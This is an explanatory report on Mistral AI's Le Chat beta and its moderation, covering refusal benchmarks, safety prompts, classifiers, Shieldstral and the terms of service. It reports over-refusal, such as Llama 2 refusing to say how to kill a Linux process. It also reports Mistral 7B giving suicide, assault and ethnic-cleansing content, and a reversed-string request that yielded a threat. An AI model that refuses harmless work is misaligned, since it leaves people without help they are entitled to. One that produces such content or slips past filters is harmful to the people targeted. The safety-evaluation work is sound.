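# Mistral AI's Le Chat Beta and Its Approach to Moderation (February 2024)

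## What Mistral launched and which limits it admitted

The French company Mistral AI released its chatbot Le Chat as a public beta on 26 February 2024, together with Mistral Large, then its most advanced language model. Mistral told users that the chatbot would warn them when a conversation headed towards sensitive material, and that the company was trying to make its models as unopinionated as possible. It published little about how it did either, so any account of Le Chat's safeguards has to draw on two short announcements, the terms of service, some developer documentation and what outsiders found when they tried the product.

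Three former Google and Meta researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. Within months investors valued it at several billion dollars, according to *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune on launch day. The company had become known for publishing its models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model writes, so that anyone could download and run the models.

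### Models, prompts and refusals

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large amount of text. Developers usually train it further on sample instructions and answers so that it works as a chatbot. The chatbot's operator then places a system prompt before the user's messages. Mistral AI's *Prompting*, a guide for developers, defines a system prompt as the input at the start of a conversation that sets the context and instructions for the model's behaviour. The developer typically controls this prompt, and the user writes only the messages that follow it.

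A chatbot refuses when it declines to answer a request. *XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test questions, separates full refusals from partial ones, in which the model mixes declining with answering. A model that refuses more is not necessarily safer, because some of the requests it refuses may be harmless. Meta's Llama 2 model, run with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions in the set. One question it mishandled was where to buy a can of coke.

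Developers can train a model to refuse requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. The resulting behaviour is part of the model's weights, so it comes with any copy of them. Operators can also put checks around a model at deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, mention classifiers, filters and monitors. A system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful content is also a safeguard of this kind, since the operator can rewrite or delete it without retraining the model. Many products use both approaches. An example in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors.

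Mistral decides whether to put any checks around the model behind a chatbot on its own website, but once it has published a model's weights, whoever downloads them makes that decision.

### The Mistral 7B controversy

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, at the end of September 2023 under a licence that allows unrestricted use. It posted a link to a torrent, which let users share the model among themselves, so the company could not take it back. A second version, Mistral 7B Instruct, had additional training for chat.

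Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher and the lead author of *XSTEST*, compiled a list of 178 questions with the model's answers. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* drew on that list and on the outlet's own tests. The model discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing, explained how to bring back racial segregation, and gave instructions for suicide and for killing one's wife. It gave seven steps when asked about attacking a woman in the street, but refused a question about beating one's wife and referred the user to a therapist. This inconsistency seems to come from the training data more than from a policy.

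Röttger mainly criticised Mistral for not being open about safety. He told 404 Media that safety "was not evaluated or even mentioned in their public comms", and that Mistral had either run no safety evaluations or decided not to release them. He argued that if the company meant to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so from the start.

Mistral AI's release page, *Mistral 7B* (2023), now describes the Instruct model as a quick demonstration that "does not have any moderation mechanism". It also invites the community to help make the model respect guardrails (added constraints on what a chatbot accepts or says). 404 Media used an archived copy of the page to show that Mistral added this note after Röttger's posts. Röttger and colleagues similarly report that they sent Mistral's team the unsafe answers, and that the company soon added the note and created a system prompt as a guardrailed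 alternative. They say the note calls the model intentionally unmoderated, but the published wording does not mention intention, so it remains unclear whether Mistral had planned to leave the model unmoderated.

Systematic tests support the criticism. On the 200 unsafe questions in *XSTEST*, by Röttger and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused 23.5%, partially refused 12.5% and answered the remaining 64%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 97.5%. *SIMPLESAFETYTESTS*, by Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues (2023), used 100 blatantly dangerous prompts on subjects such as fraud, child abuse and self-harm. Without a system prompt, Mistral's model answered 49% of them unsafely, compared with 1% for GPT-4 and none for Anthropic's Claude 2.1. Mistral's model did better on the harmless questions in *XSTEST*, fully refusing 0.8% of them, compared with 6.4% for GPT-4. Users who had run into Llama 2's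 refusals could reasonably count the Mistral model's low refusal rate as a merit.

In October 2023 the company offered a remedy that didn't require changing the model. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the technical paper on the model, proposed an optional safety prompt, a short system prompt telling the model to avoid harmful content. It reported that the model declined all 175 unsafe requests with this prompt. Outside testers who used the prompt also found a large improvement, but the model still failed some of their tests. Vidgen and colleagues counted 10% unsafe answers. Röttger and colleagues found that the model fully answered seven unsafe questions, while its full refusals of harmless questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%. The gap between these results and Mistral's is probably due to the choice of test questions, and it is a good reason not to rely on a developer's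 own figure.

Le Chat's moderation seems to continue this approach. Within five months of the controversy, Mistral was running its own public chatbot and again described its safeguard as added at the system level.

### The launch of 26 February 2024

Mistral published two announcements that day. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) presented the new models and their benchmark scores. Mistral Large worked in English, French, Spanish, German and Italian and could take in 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) at once. Mistral ranked it second in the world, after GPT-4, among models generally available through an API, the interface other software uses to access a model. The restriction to API models mattered because, as The Decoder's *Mistral launches new flagship LLM as European GPT-4 competition* pointed out, Google had a more capable model, Ultra, which it did not yet offer that way.

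The chatbot had its own page, Mistral AI's *Le Chat* (2024). Users could choose among three models:

- Mistral Large, the new flagship.
- Mistral Small, which Mistral had optimised for speed and cost.
- Mistral Next, a prototype that Mistral had designed to give brief answers.

Mistral AI called Le Chat "a first demonstration" of what customers could build with its models and deploy in their businesses, and "a pedagogical and fun way" to explore its technology. The companion announcement mentions the chatbot near the end, as a "beta assistant demonstrator". Mistral thus presented Le Chat largely as a way to show off its models, but the public treated it as a product. Interest was so heavy on the first day that the service was unavailable for part of it, according to a company executive's account in Fortune.

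Mistral offered le Chat Enterprise to paying organisations. It promised that customers could deploy the product themselves and would get "fine-grained moderation mechanisms". It gave no price and didn't describe the mechanisms, but invited organisations to get in touch. The Decoder applied the warnings about questionable content to this business version. In Mistral's own text, the warnings apply to the ordinary chatbot, which anyone could sign up to test, and the finer controls are an addition for businesses.

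Mistral also changed how it distributed its best work with Mistral Large, which, unlike Mistral 7B, was not open for anyone to download. Customers could use it through Mistral's own platform, negotiate access to the weights for sensitive uses on their own machines, or go through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service and Mistral's first distribution partner. Microsoft announced a multi-year partnership under which it would supply computing infrastructure for training and running Mistral's models, sell access to them, and explore joint work on models for particular customers, including European public bodies. Microsoft also invested in Mistral; Fortune reported that the investment was small and its terms were not disclosed.

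The Azure deal matters for the safeguards because it made Mistral Large available separately from Le Chat. Microsoft told customers they could add its own moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, to what they built. Mistral AI said that Mistral Large's precise instruction-following let developers design their own moderation policies, and that it had used this to set up Le Chat's moderation. As far as the announcements show, a company that put Mistral Large into its own product would not have received Le Chat's warnings with it. Findings about Le Chat therefore do not necessarily apply to Mistral Large in other products, or vice versa.

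### The limits Mistral admitted

Mistral was open about the chatbot being unfinished. In the Le Chat announcement Mistral AI conceded the following:

- Le Chat could not access the internet, "so it may be inaccurate or answer with outdated information".
- It might have "quirks that have crept in", which Mistral asked users to report.
- There would be occasions when it "could reason better".
- There would be occasions when it was "not as helpful or unbiased as it should be".
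- Mistral was working to make its models "as useful and as little opinionated as possible", and much in them still needed improvement.

The lack of internet access is the only specific limit Mistral listed. It mentioned quirks, weak reasoning and bias in a request for feedback, but gave no examples and did not say how often they occurred. A reader could not have learned from this list whether to be more careful with a legal question than with a coding problem. Mistral's account of inaccuracy is also too narrow. Lack of web access explains outdated answers, but language models also make false statements about matters well covered in their training data, and a search tool does not fix that.

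The phrase "as little opinionated as possible" is the hardest to interpret, because Mistral never defined it. It could refer to political views, moralising, refusals, or all of these. In *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), a manifesto from the week of the Mistral 7B release, the company objected that providers of closed models keep full control over the generated content, and argued that developers should set the guardrails and editorial tone themselves. Jiang and colleagues gave a related example: with each company's system prompt switched on, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program), while Mistral's model explained it. Mistral therefore probably meant a model that imposes few of its maker's judgements and leaves restrictions to whoever deploys it.

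Le Chat did not fit that ideal well. Its flagship model was closed, Mistral ran the service, and ordinary users depended on Mistral's choices in the way the manifesto had criticised. Business customers had finer controls, so their position was closer to the original promise.

### No safety results

Neither announcement contains the result of a safety test. Mistral AI reported scores for general knowledge, common-sense reasoning, mathematics, coding and performance in four European languages besides English. The closest to a safety measure is TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Mistral stated that the figures described the pretrained models, before the additional training that turns them into assistants, so they are little guide to how Le Chat would respond to users.

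Mistral gave no refusal rates for harmful or harmless requests, and no findings from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output. It did not list the topics that would trigger a warning, estimate how often the warnings would misfire, or describe what safety training, if any, Mistral Large had received. Either Mistral had not run the tests or it had not released them, the same two possibilities Röttger had raised the previous September. But it had published a refusal figure for its much smaller model in October 2023, so inexperience does not easily explain the omission four months later. Developers still vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

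Mistral retired the launch version of Mistral Large, 24.02, on 16 June 2025, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 1.0*. Requests to a retired model fail under Mistral AI's *Model lifecycle policy*, so nobody can now repeat tests of that version through the company's API. On 28 May 2026, the company relaunched Le Chat as Vibe, an agent for office work and coding, according to Mistral AI's *Vibe gets to work* (2026).

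## How the adjustable moderation worked

Mistral AI described Le Chat's safeguard in one sentence of the launch post, saying that a "tunable system-level moderation mechanism" would warn users "in a non-invasive way" when they pushed the conversation towards answers that might be sensitive or controversial. The only other known detail is that Mistral AI used Mistral Large's instruction-following ability to set up the mechanism. The company referred readers to its terms of service for more on its approach. No public copy of the prompt, categories or thresholds behind the warnings is known.

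"Tunable" presumably means that whoever operates the chatbot can change what counts as sensitive without retraining the model. The post mentions no such control for ordinary users. The remark about instruction-following suggests that Mistral wrote its policy in plain words and had a language model apply it. Mistral had already published two ways of doing this for Mistral 7B, though neither is confirmed as Le Chat's design. A safety prompt tells the model how to answer, while a self-reflection prompt makes a model label a piece of text so that other software can act on the label. Warnings fit the self-reflection prompt better, since software needs some kind of label before it can display a notice, but Mistral could also have instructed the model to include warnings in its answers.

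### The safety prompt

A developer turns on the safety prompt by enabling the safe_prompt setting when sending a user's message to Mistral's API. Mistral's software then puts four fixed sentences before the message, instructing the model to be caring, respectful and truthful, to be useful "yet securely", to avoid "harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content", and to promote fairness and positivity. Mistral AI's documentation page *Safe Prompt* uses a request for the best French cheese as its example.

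Nothing else checks the question or the answer, so the result depends on how the model interprets four rather vague sentences. "Negative content", for example, could include a harsh film review or an account of a massacre.

In the Mistral 7B paper, Mistral AI tested the prompt in three ways:

- **Unsafe requests.** The model declined all 175.
- **General usefulness.** On MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks with answers scored out of ten, Mistral 7B Instruct averaged 6.84 without a system prompt, 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with the one Meta wrote for Llama 2.
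- **A harmless question that sounds violent.** This was the Linux question, which Mistral 7B answered and Llama 2 refused, each with its maker's prompt.

The MT-Bench comparison is the most informative of these because Mistral changed only the prompt. The scores varied by 0.05 to 0.07 points over ten runs, so the differences are probably real. Mistral's prompt lowered the model's score by about a quarter of a point, a little over half as much as Meta's did.

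The Linux question is much weaker evidence. Mistral changed the model and the prompt together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Both models answered correctly when Mistral removed the system prompts, which means that Meta's prompt helped cause the refusal. Because it is a single question, it shows that this kind of mistake happens but not how often.

Refusing all 175 requests is a decent result for requests like the ones Mistral chose, though a model that wrongly answered 1.7% of such requests would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. The result doesn't cover requests worded differently, and a model that refused everything would have scored just as well.

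When Röttger and colleagues tested this prompt, the model still gave instructions for theft and fraud. It refused to justify discrimination against non-binary and Romani people but argued for discrimination against trans and disabled people. It also wrongly refused to help a film director blow up a fake hospital. They concluded that system prompts were a "crude and inconsistent" way to steer a model.

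Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to help write 100 harmful and 100 harmless "how to" questions and sampled twenty answers to each. With Mistral's prompt, compliance with the harmful questions fell from 65% to 31% in the first version of Mistral 7B Instruct, and from 27% to 5% in the second. Meta's prompt worked better on both models, reducing compliance to 20% and 0%. Neither Mistral model refused any of the harmless questions under Mistral's prompt. Röttger and colleagues did find false refusals, probably because they wrote their questions to resemble unsafe ones, while Zheng and colleagues used questions such as how to build a sturdy bridge.

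### More refusals or better judgement?

A safety prompt could help a model recognise harmful requests, or it could simply make the model more likely to refuse. Zheng and colleagues compared these explanations by examining the internal activity of eight models just after they had processed a question. Without a safety prompt, the activity for harmful questions was already largely separate from the activity for harmless ones. Adding a prompt didn't noticeably increase this separation, but it shifted the activity for both kinds of question in the direction in which the models refused more often.

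Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, reached a similar conclusion from the answers of 13 newer models, none of them Mistral's. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how ready they are to say yes. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *F* the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let *z* convert a share into a position on the normal curve. Then:

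- discriminability is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and a higher value means that the model separates safe from unsafe requests better;
- the response criterion is *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)], and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily.

The type of system prompt explained about 29% of the variation in the criterion left over after accounting for other factors, but only 8% for discriminability. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. The evidence is weaker for the three most advanced models, which received only 28 to 30 requests each.

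Mistral 7B may be a partial exception. Using the full-refusal rates that Röttger and colleagues measured, the criterion falls from about 1.6 to 0.1 when Mistral's prompt is on, and discriminability rises from about 1.7 to 2.5. The greater readiness to refuse is still the larger change, and the estimates without the prompt rest on just two refused harmless questions. But the prompt does seem to have also helped the model distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones.

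If Mistral had relied on a safety prompt alone, Le Chat would have refused some additional harmless requests. That would have conflicted with Mistral's wish for models that are "as little opinionated as possible", and it may be why the company chose to warn users. This is a guess, since Mistral gave no reason.

### The self-reflection prompt

With a self-reflection prompt, a language model classifies text in a separate call from the one that answers the user. The operator sends the model a user's message or a model-generated answer, along with a list of categories and their definitions, and the model replies with one label. The operator's software then looks up the action for that label, which may be to do nothing, show a notice, or block the text.

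The Mistral 7B paper describes a label for acceptable text and three categories of problem: illegal activities such as terrorism or fraud; hateful, harassing or violent content, including self-harm; and unqualified advice on subjects such as law, medicine or finance. The operator then chooses which categories to filter. A forum operator, for example, might remove hateful posts but allow amateur tax advice.

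Operators can also rewrite the definitions. The sample prompt in the documentation has the model answer with a single label: physical harm, economic harm, fraud, or "not moderated" for everything else. Its definitions are broad. Physical harm includes operating water and power systems, economic harm includes gambling, and fraud includes plagiarism, so the model might well label an engineer's routine question about a pumping station as physical harm. Mistral AI tells developers to adjust the prompt to their own uses.

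Operators can tune this moderation, but it depends on a model that follows instructions precisely, the ability Mistral credited for Le Chat's setup. A one-word label doesn't indicate how confident the model is, so an operator who wants only the clearest cases has to reword the prompt.

Mistral AI reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% for Mistral 7B on a hand-picked, balanced set of adversarial and ordinary prompts. Mistral counted acceptable prompts as positives, rather than harmful ones, so the figures mean that 99.4% of the prompts the model labeled acceptable were acceptable, and that it correctly labeled 95.6% of all the acceptable prompts.

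If the set contained 500 acceptable and 500 adversarial prompts (Mistral did not give its size), the model passed 478 of the acceptable prompts and flagged the other 22. Since 99.4% of the passed prompts were acceptable, it must also have passed about 3 adversarial prompts and flagged the other 497.

Real users presumably send far fewer adversarial prompts than acceptable ones. If 1% of 100,000 prompts are adversarial and the error rates stay the same, the results look like this:

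| | Balanced set of 1,000 | 100,000 prompts, 1% adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable prompts flagged | 22 | about 4,360 |
| Adversarial prompts flagged | 497 | about 990 |
| Adversarial prompts passed | 3 | about 6 |
| Share of flags that are false | 4% | 81% |

So about 4,360 of some 5,350 flags are false, although the model is as accurate as before. Acceptable prompts are so common that a 4.4% error rate on them produces far more false flags than true ones. Mistral's own measure of precision would still rise to nearly 100%, because almost every prompt that passes is acceptable. False flags outnumber true ones whenever fewer than about 4% of prompts are adversarial.

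The 1% figure and the use of these error rates for Le Chat are both assumptions. Mistral measured the rates on Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than Mistral Large, using hand-picked prompts that may be easier or harder to judge than what people type into a chatbot. The real share of Le Chat's warnings that are false could be well above or below 81%, but false warnings would be rare only if the error rate on harmless messages were extremely low.

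### Warning compared with blocking

What follows is inference from these numbers, since Mistral published no data on how users responded to the warnings.

If an operator blocks every flagged prompt in the example, about 4,360 people with legitimate requests get no answer. If it shows a notice and lets the answer through, the same people are only briefly distracted. Each labelling error then does much less harm, so an operator that warns users can reasonably flag more borderline material than one that blocks. This seems to me the best argument for the "non-invasive" design, and a fairly good one for a general-purpose chatbot.

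The drawback is that about 990 adversarial prompts also get through with a notice attached. A warning can help someone who has drifted into a difficult subject, or who might otherwise take a chatbot's medical advice as a doctor's. It does very little against deliberate misuse unless the model itself refuses or the operator adds a block, because someone who wants instructions for fraud already knows the subject is sensitive. If four out of five notices are mistaken, users may also learn to ignore them all.

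An operator can treat categories differently, for example by warning about unqualified advice but blocking requests concerning child abuse. Mistral did not disclose whether Le Chat did this.

### The classifier of November 2024

On 7 November 2024 Mistral released a moderation classifier, a separate model trained to score text against harm categories. Mistral stated in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that the same API powered the moderation service in Le Chat. This is the clearest public link between Le Chat and a documented moderation tool, but it applies to November. Mistral built the classifier on Ministral 8B 24.10, a language model whose version number dates it to October 2024, so Le Chat must have used something else when it launched in February.

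The classifier covers nine categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, dangerous and criminal content, self-harm, health, financial advice, law, and personal information. Mistral trained it on eleven languages in particular, including Arabic, Chinese and French. It can score a single text or the last message of a conversation, using the earlier messages as context. For each category it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag based on a threshold Mistral chose from internal tests. Operators can ignore the flag and set their own threshold, so they can adjust the sensitivity, which a one-word label doesn't allow.

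The classifier can flag messages that are safe. Mistral AI's tutorial *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service* uses a request for advice on investing in a technology start-up as its example of a safe message, but the classifier flagged it as financial. Mistral explained that the tutorial focused mainly on the first five categories and that developers could set thresholds themselves.

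The choice of categories matters a great deal once software acts on the scores. Mistral AI's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API* is a worked example that runs as follows:

1. The software asks Mistral Large for several draft answers to the user's message.
2. The classifier scores each draft in all nine categories.
3. The software notes each draft's highest score and picks the draft for which that score is lowest.
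4. If even this draft scores 0.2 or more, the user gets a stock apology and no answer.

A developer who copied these settings would probably have a chatbot that refused the investment question. In the code comments, Mistral tells developers to choose the categories and threshold for their own case. The example also blocks content where Le Chat gave a warning, so it shows how developers can add a classifier around a model but is poor evidence of what Le Chat's users saw.

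Mistral measured the classifier on an internal test set and reported a score for each category that summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Mistral's current documentation, *Moderation & Guardrailing*, lists precision of 0.8 to 1.0 and recall of 0.7 to 1.0 depending on the category, though Mistral doesn't specify which version these figures describe. If harmful text now counts as the positive, a recall of 0.7 means the classifier misses three in ten violations in the weakest category. These figures aren't comparable with the 99.4% and 95.6% for the self-reflection prompt, which were measured with acceptable prompts as positives and on different test data.

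Performance can drop in languages the classifier wasn't trained on. In an outside test, *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, Assoudi (2025) ran 630 comments in Moroccan Arabic through several moderation systems. Mistral's and OpenAI's classifiers each caught about 47% of the toxic comments, and both tended to miss insults that relied on local idiom. Assoudi founded the company that sells the winning system, and that company supplied some of the test's annotations, so the system's lead deserves some suspicion. The results for Mistral and OpenAI are more believable, since Assoudi had no obvious reason to favour either.

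### The 2026 replacements

On 1 March 2026, Mistral released a new classifier, described in Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026). It can take in 128,000 tokens, enough for very long conversations. Mistral split dangerous and criminal content into two categories and added one for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), bringing the total to eleven. It deprecated the 2024 classifier at the end of March, and Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* tells developers to move to the new one.

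Mistral has also deprecated safe_prompt in favour of Custom Guardrails. With these, a developer lists categories and thresholds in the API request, and Mistral runs the classifier before the message reaches the model. If any score is too high, Mistral returns an error instead of passing the message to the model. Setting a category's threshold to 1 turns that category off. Mistral's terms deal separately with what a customer takes on by switching off its filters. The developer can also choose whether a message goes through if the classifier fails.

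The Custom Guardrail replaced a four-sentence safety prompt that left the decision to the model that was answering. The guardrail instead applies a numerical rule that the developer can inspect and change. It blocks rather than warns, so a developer who wants a warning like Le Chat's has to build one from the scores. It also checks only what the user sends. Mistral AI had earlier given an example of why answers need checking too: a user asked Mistral Large to reverse a string of letters, and the result was a threat, which the classifier flagged as violence. A check on the input alone would have to recognise the threat spelled backwards.

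With Shieldstral, which Mistral released on 4 August 2026, the operator again writes the policy in words. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that no fixed list of categories suits everyone, because the same text may be fine in a tool for security researchers and harmful on a mental-health platform. The operator supplies context, a yes-or-no question such as whether a text promotes violence, and the text or image to judge. The model calculates how strongly it favours "yes" over "no" as its next word, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

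In one example in Mistral AI's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a child on an educational platform asks for a scary story about monsters that eat people, and the request receives a score of 0.531. An operator using the default threshold of 0.5 or a stricter one of 0.3 would flag the request, but an operator using 0.7 would let it through.

The method resembles the self-reflection prompt of 2023, except that Mistral trained this model specifically for the job. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) used about 54 million training examples. Many paired the same harmful text with a question it matched and a closely related question it didn't, to train the model to judge text against the policy it was given instead of reacting to anything unpleasant. On a test with categories unlike those in its training, the model scored 91.3% on F1, a measure that combines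 precision and recall. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, which is nearly seven times larger, scored 94.1% but is slower because it writes out its reasoning first. The two models tied at 84.9% on ordinary text-safety tests.

Mistral published Shieldstral's weights but offers no API for it, so operators have to run it on their own machines. The announcement does not mention Le Chat or Vibe.

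## What the terms said about moderation, responsibility and data

The launch post referred readers to Mistral's terms of service for its approach to moderation. No copy of the Le Chat Terms of Service from February or March 2024 has been found, so it is unclear what the first users agreed to. The closest document from that year is an October 2024 copy of Mistral AI's *Terms of service* for customers who use its models through a cloud provider. It lists the Le Chat terms as a separate contract that doesn't apply to those customers. The cloud terms help show how Mistral handled moderation as a legal matter, but Le Chat's users may not have agreed to anything similar.

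### Filters in the cloud terms

Mistral defined Filters as "automatic mechanisms such as moderation prompts" that it adds to its models to screen or remove offensive, inappropriate or illicit content from the output. The definition doesn't cover user input or mention warnings.

Mistral promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to keep its services from producing such content. In contracts, this phrase generally means that a company must try as hard as makes business sense but need not succeed. Mistral gave no error rate or list of categories, so a customer who received an offensive answer would have struggled to show that Mistral had not tried hard enough.

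Customers could switch the Filters off. Those who did so agreed that:

- Mistral did not warrant that the output would be free of offensive, inappropriate or illicit content.
- They were solely responsible for how they used the output.
- They would not use it unlawfully or to harm Mistral or anyone else.

Most of this responsibility fell on customers even with the Filters on. Elsewhere in the contract, Mistral AI made customers solely responsible for their use of prompts and outputs, and barred unlawful uses. It supplied the service "as is" and told customers not to assume that the output would always be inoffensive. A customer who turned the Filters off therefore lost the filtering and any claim they might have based on Mistral's promise to make an effort. That claim was probably not worth much, particularly as Mistral capped its total liability at twelve months of fees.

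Customers also had to do some of the moderating. Mistral required them to include any relevant moderation prompt in what they sent to the model, "especially" if they had deactivated the Filters, which implies that the duty also applied to customers who kept them on. A company that built a homework helper on Mistral Large, for example, would have had to write its own instructions about violent material and warn pupils that answers could be wrong.

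There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way. Mistral had no access to cloud customers' prompts and outputs, so it could not notice a filter failing in a particular product, and the customer knows whether its users are children or security researchers. But Mistral did not explain in the contract what its Filters caught, which makes it hard for a customer to write a good replacement.

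### Responsibility in Le Chat's later terms

By 6 February 2025 Mistral had moved its services under one general contract, with extra conditions for each product. The French version, Mistral AI's *Conditions Générales de Service* (2025), has a shorter clause on filters, which says that Mistral applied output filters to certain services and that users who disabled them became solely responsible for the output. Users who kept the filters on had sole responsibility only for how they used the output, including checking that it was accurate and suitable. Under these terms, disabling the filters does seem to shift some responsibility to the user. The promise of reasonable efforts against offensive output does not appear.

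Mistral did not say whether Le Chat was one of the services with filters. Its conditions for Le Chat let users turn off certain features but did not mention filters, so the clause on filters may have mattered mainly to developers.

The terms also put more of the financial risk on users, who agreed to cover Mistral's costs if a third party brought a claim over their prompts or outputs. Mistral limited its own liability to €100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was higher. For free users, the limit was €100, as far as the law allowed.

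Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers in the European Economic Area* (2026), which covers the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway and is effective from 7 April 2026, no longer includes the indemnity, the cap or the clause on output filters. Users are still solely responsible for what they do with the output. Mistral tells them to verify it and not to use it as a substitute for legal, tax or medical advice, which is more specific than the launch post's remark that Le Chat "may be inaccurate".

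The minimum age was 13 in both versions, and minors needed a parent's permission.

### Prohibited uses

Mistral's Usage Policy lists what users may not do. The copy bundled with the February 2025 terms is dated 6 February 2024, but the year is probably a mistake for 2025, since the policy names Le Chat, which Mistral had not yet released on that date, and the rest of the bundle is dated 2025. If the 2024 date is correct, the policy already applied when Le Chat launched.

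The policy opens with the principle that technology should be as neutral as possible, which is close to the launch post's "as little opinionated as possible". Mistral AI then prohibited ten kinds of use:

- illegal activity
- sexual abuse of minors
- intimate images made without consent
- hate and discrimination
- violence and threats
- self-harm
- fraud
- misinformation
- invasion of privacy
- professional advice from people without the qualifications to give it

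Some of these bans require judgements about opinions, such as those on Holocaust denial and on conspiracy theories that could harm others. Mistral could answer that the model should be neutral but that there should be limits on how people use it. That would be consistent and would fit the company's habit of placing responsibility on users. But once Mistral enforces the policy inside its own chatbot, it has to make those judgements itself.

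Some of the wording is very broad. Mistral prohibited content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, and gave the military and war as examples. Taken literally, that includes a pupil's essay on trench warfare. Mistral surely does not intend this, but a cautious user can rely only on the text.

The policy also doesn't match the categories of the November 2024 classifier. The classifier flags sexual content, which the policy has no general ban on. It also flags financial and medical subjects, whereas the policy forbids *providing* advice without a qualification. That rule seems aimed at someone who passes Le Chat's legal analysis on to a client, and probably not at someone asking about their own tax return. A message can therefore trigger the classifier without breaking any rule.

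Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025), effective from 28 November, keeps nearly the same list and adds the infringement of other people's rights. It doesn't cover products running on a customer's or partner's infrastructure, or Mistral's open models, so it doesn't bind someone who downloads an open model. Partners' customers have other obligations. For example, Mistral forbids them to bypass its moderation in its *Partner-served deployment terms*.

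### Monitoring and suspension

Moderation in the terms mostly means Mistral checking what users do, rather than showing them a helpful notice as in the launch post. The 2025 conditions for Le Chat allowed Mistral to monitor use automatically to enforce its rules and keep the service secure. The 2026 consumer terms added that Mistral may review, remove or disable prompts and outputs that break the rules. It may use automated tools to find them, with human review where the law requires it.

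A single message could lead to both a warning on the user's screen and a record kept by Mistral. Mistral has not disclosed whether the same system produces both, so a user who sees a warning can't tell whether the company also considers the message a possible violation.

Mistral can suspend or close an account for breaking the rules. It also reports users to the authorities for material showing the sexual abuse of minors. In 2025, users who thought Mistral had made a mistake could write to its support address, but the company did not promise advance notice. Under the 2026 terms, it gives notice where possible and lets the user fix the problem, unless the breach requires immediate closure or cannot be fixed.

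It is less clear who decides on suspensions. In its *Politique de confidentialité* (2025), the privacy policy from the same day as the 2025 terms, Mistral AI said it did not use automated decision-making when handling personal data. If so, a person must make that decision after the software flags something, but Mistral did not describe such a step.

Under the 2025 terms, users agreed to report any content that broke the Usage Policy, even if Le Chat had produced it unprompted. The 2026 terms make reporting optional and allow Mistral to restrict people who repeatedly send unfounded reports.

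### The ban on bypassing and testing

Both versions forbid users from interfering with or bypassing the moderation, so jailbreaking Le Chat breaks the contract. Mistral AI's *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* contains the same ban.

The clause also covers vulnerability tests, penetration tests and "similar testing". This wording could apply to a researcher who sends Le Chat a list of harmful questions and counts the refusals. The researcher would also be asking for content that the Usage Policy prohibits. Röttger and colleagues did not face these restrictions with Mistral 7B, because its licence allowed unrestricted use.

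The clause made no exception for researchers, though Mistral might never enforce it against one. The company had published no safety results for Le Chat at launch, so outside tests were the obvious way to get such results, but a careful university lawyer might well advise against running them.

### Training on conversations

Mistral also uses what people type into Le Chat to train its models. The rules have depended on the subscription:

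| Plan | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Used for training, with no off switch in the terms | Used unless the user opts out |
| Pro | Used unless the user switches it off | Used unless the user opts out |
| Student | Not mentioned | Used unless the user opts out |
| Team and Enterprise | Not used unless the customer opts in | Not used |

The 2026 entry for Team and Enterprise comes from an April 2026 copy of Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy*. The other 2026 entries come from the European consumer terms.

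In 2025 Mistral AI justified the training by its "legitimate interest" in offering advanced models, a legal basis that does not require the user's consent. It promised to make commercially reasonable efforts to remove identifying details first. It kept account holders' conversations in identifiable form until they deleted their accounts. It kept API customers' prompts and outputs for 30 days for moderation, unless it had exempted the customer.

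The difference between free and Pro users led to a complaint to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The OECD recorded the complaint in an entry dated 11 February 2025, *Mistral AI Faces Data Privacy Controversy Over Chatbot ‘Le Chat’*. The details come from *Mistral AI Faces Lawsuit Over Personal Data Breach*, a blog post based on a report by the French outlet L'Informé. The blog post's title is misleading, because the post describes a complaint to a regulator about training data, not a lawsuit or a leak.

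According to the post, the lawyer Jérémy Roche argued that Mistral had made the right to object depend on a subscription costing $15 a month. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, normally requires that people be able to exercise their rights free of charge. A Mistral spokesperson replied that the company "has always provided its users the ability to opt-out". The post includes this reply but also states that Mistral had not officially responded, so the post is not a very reliable source.

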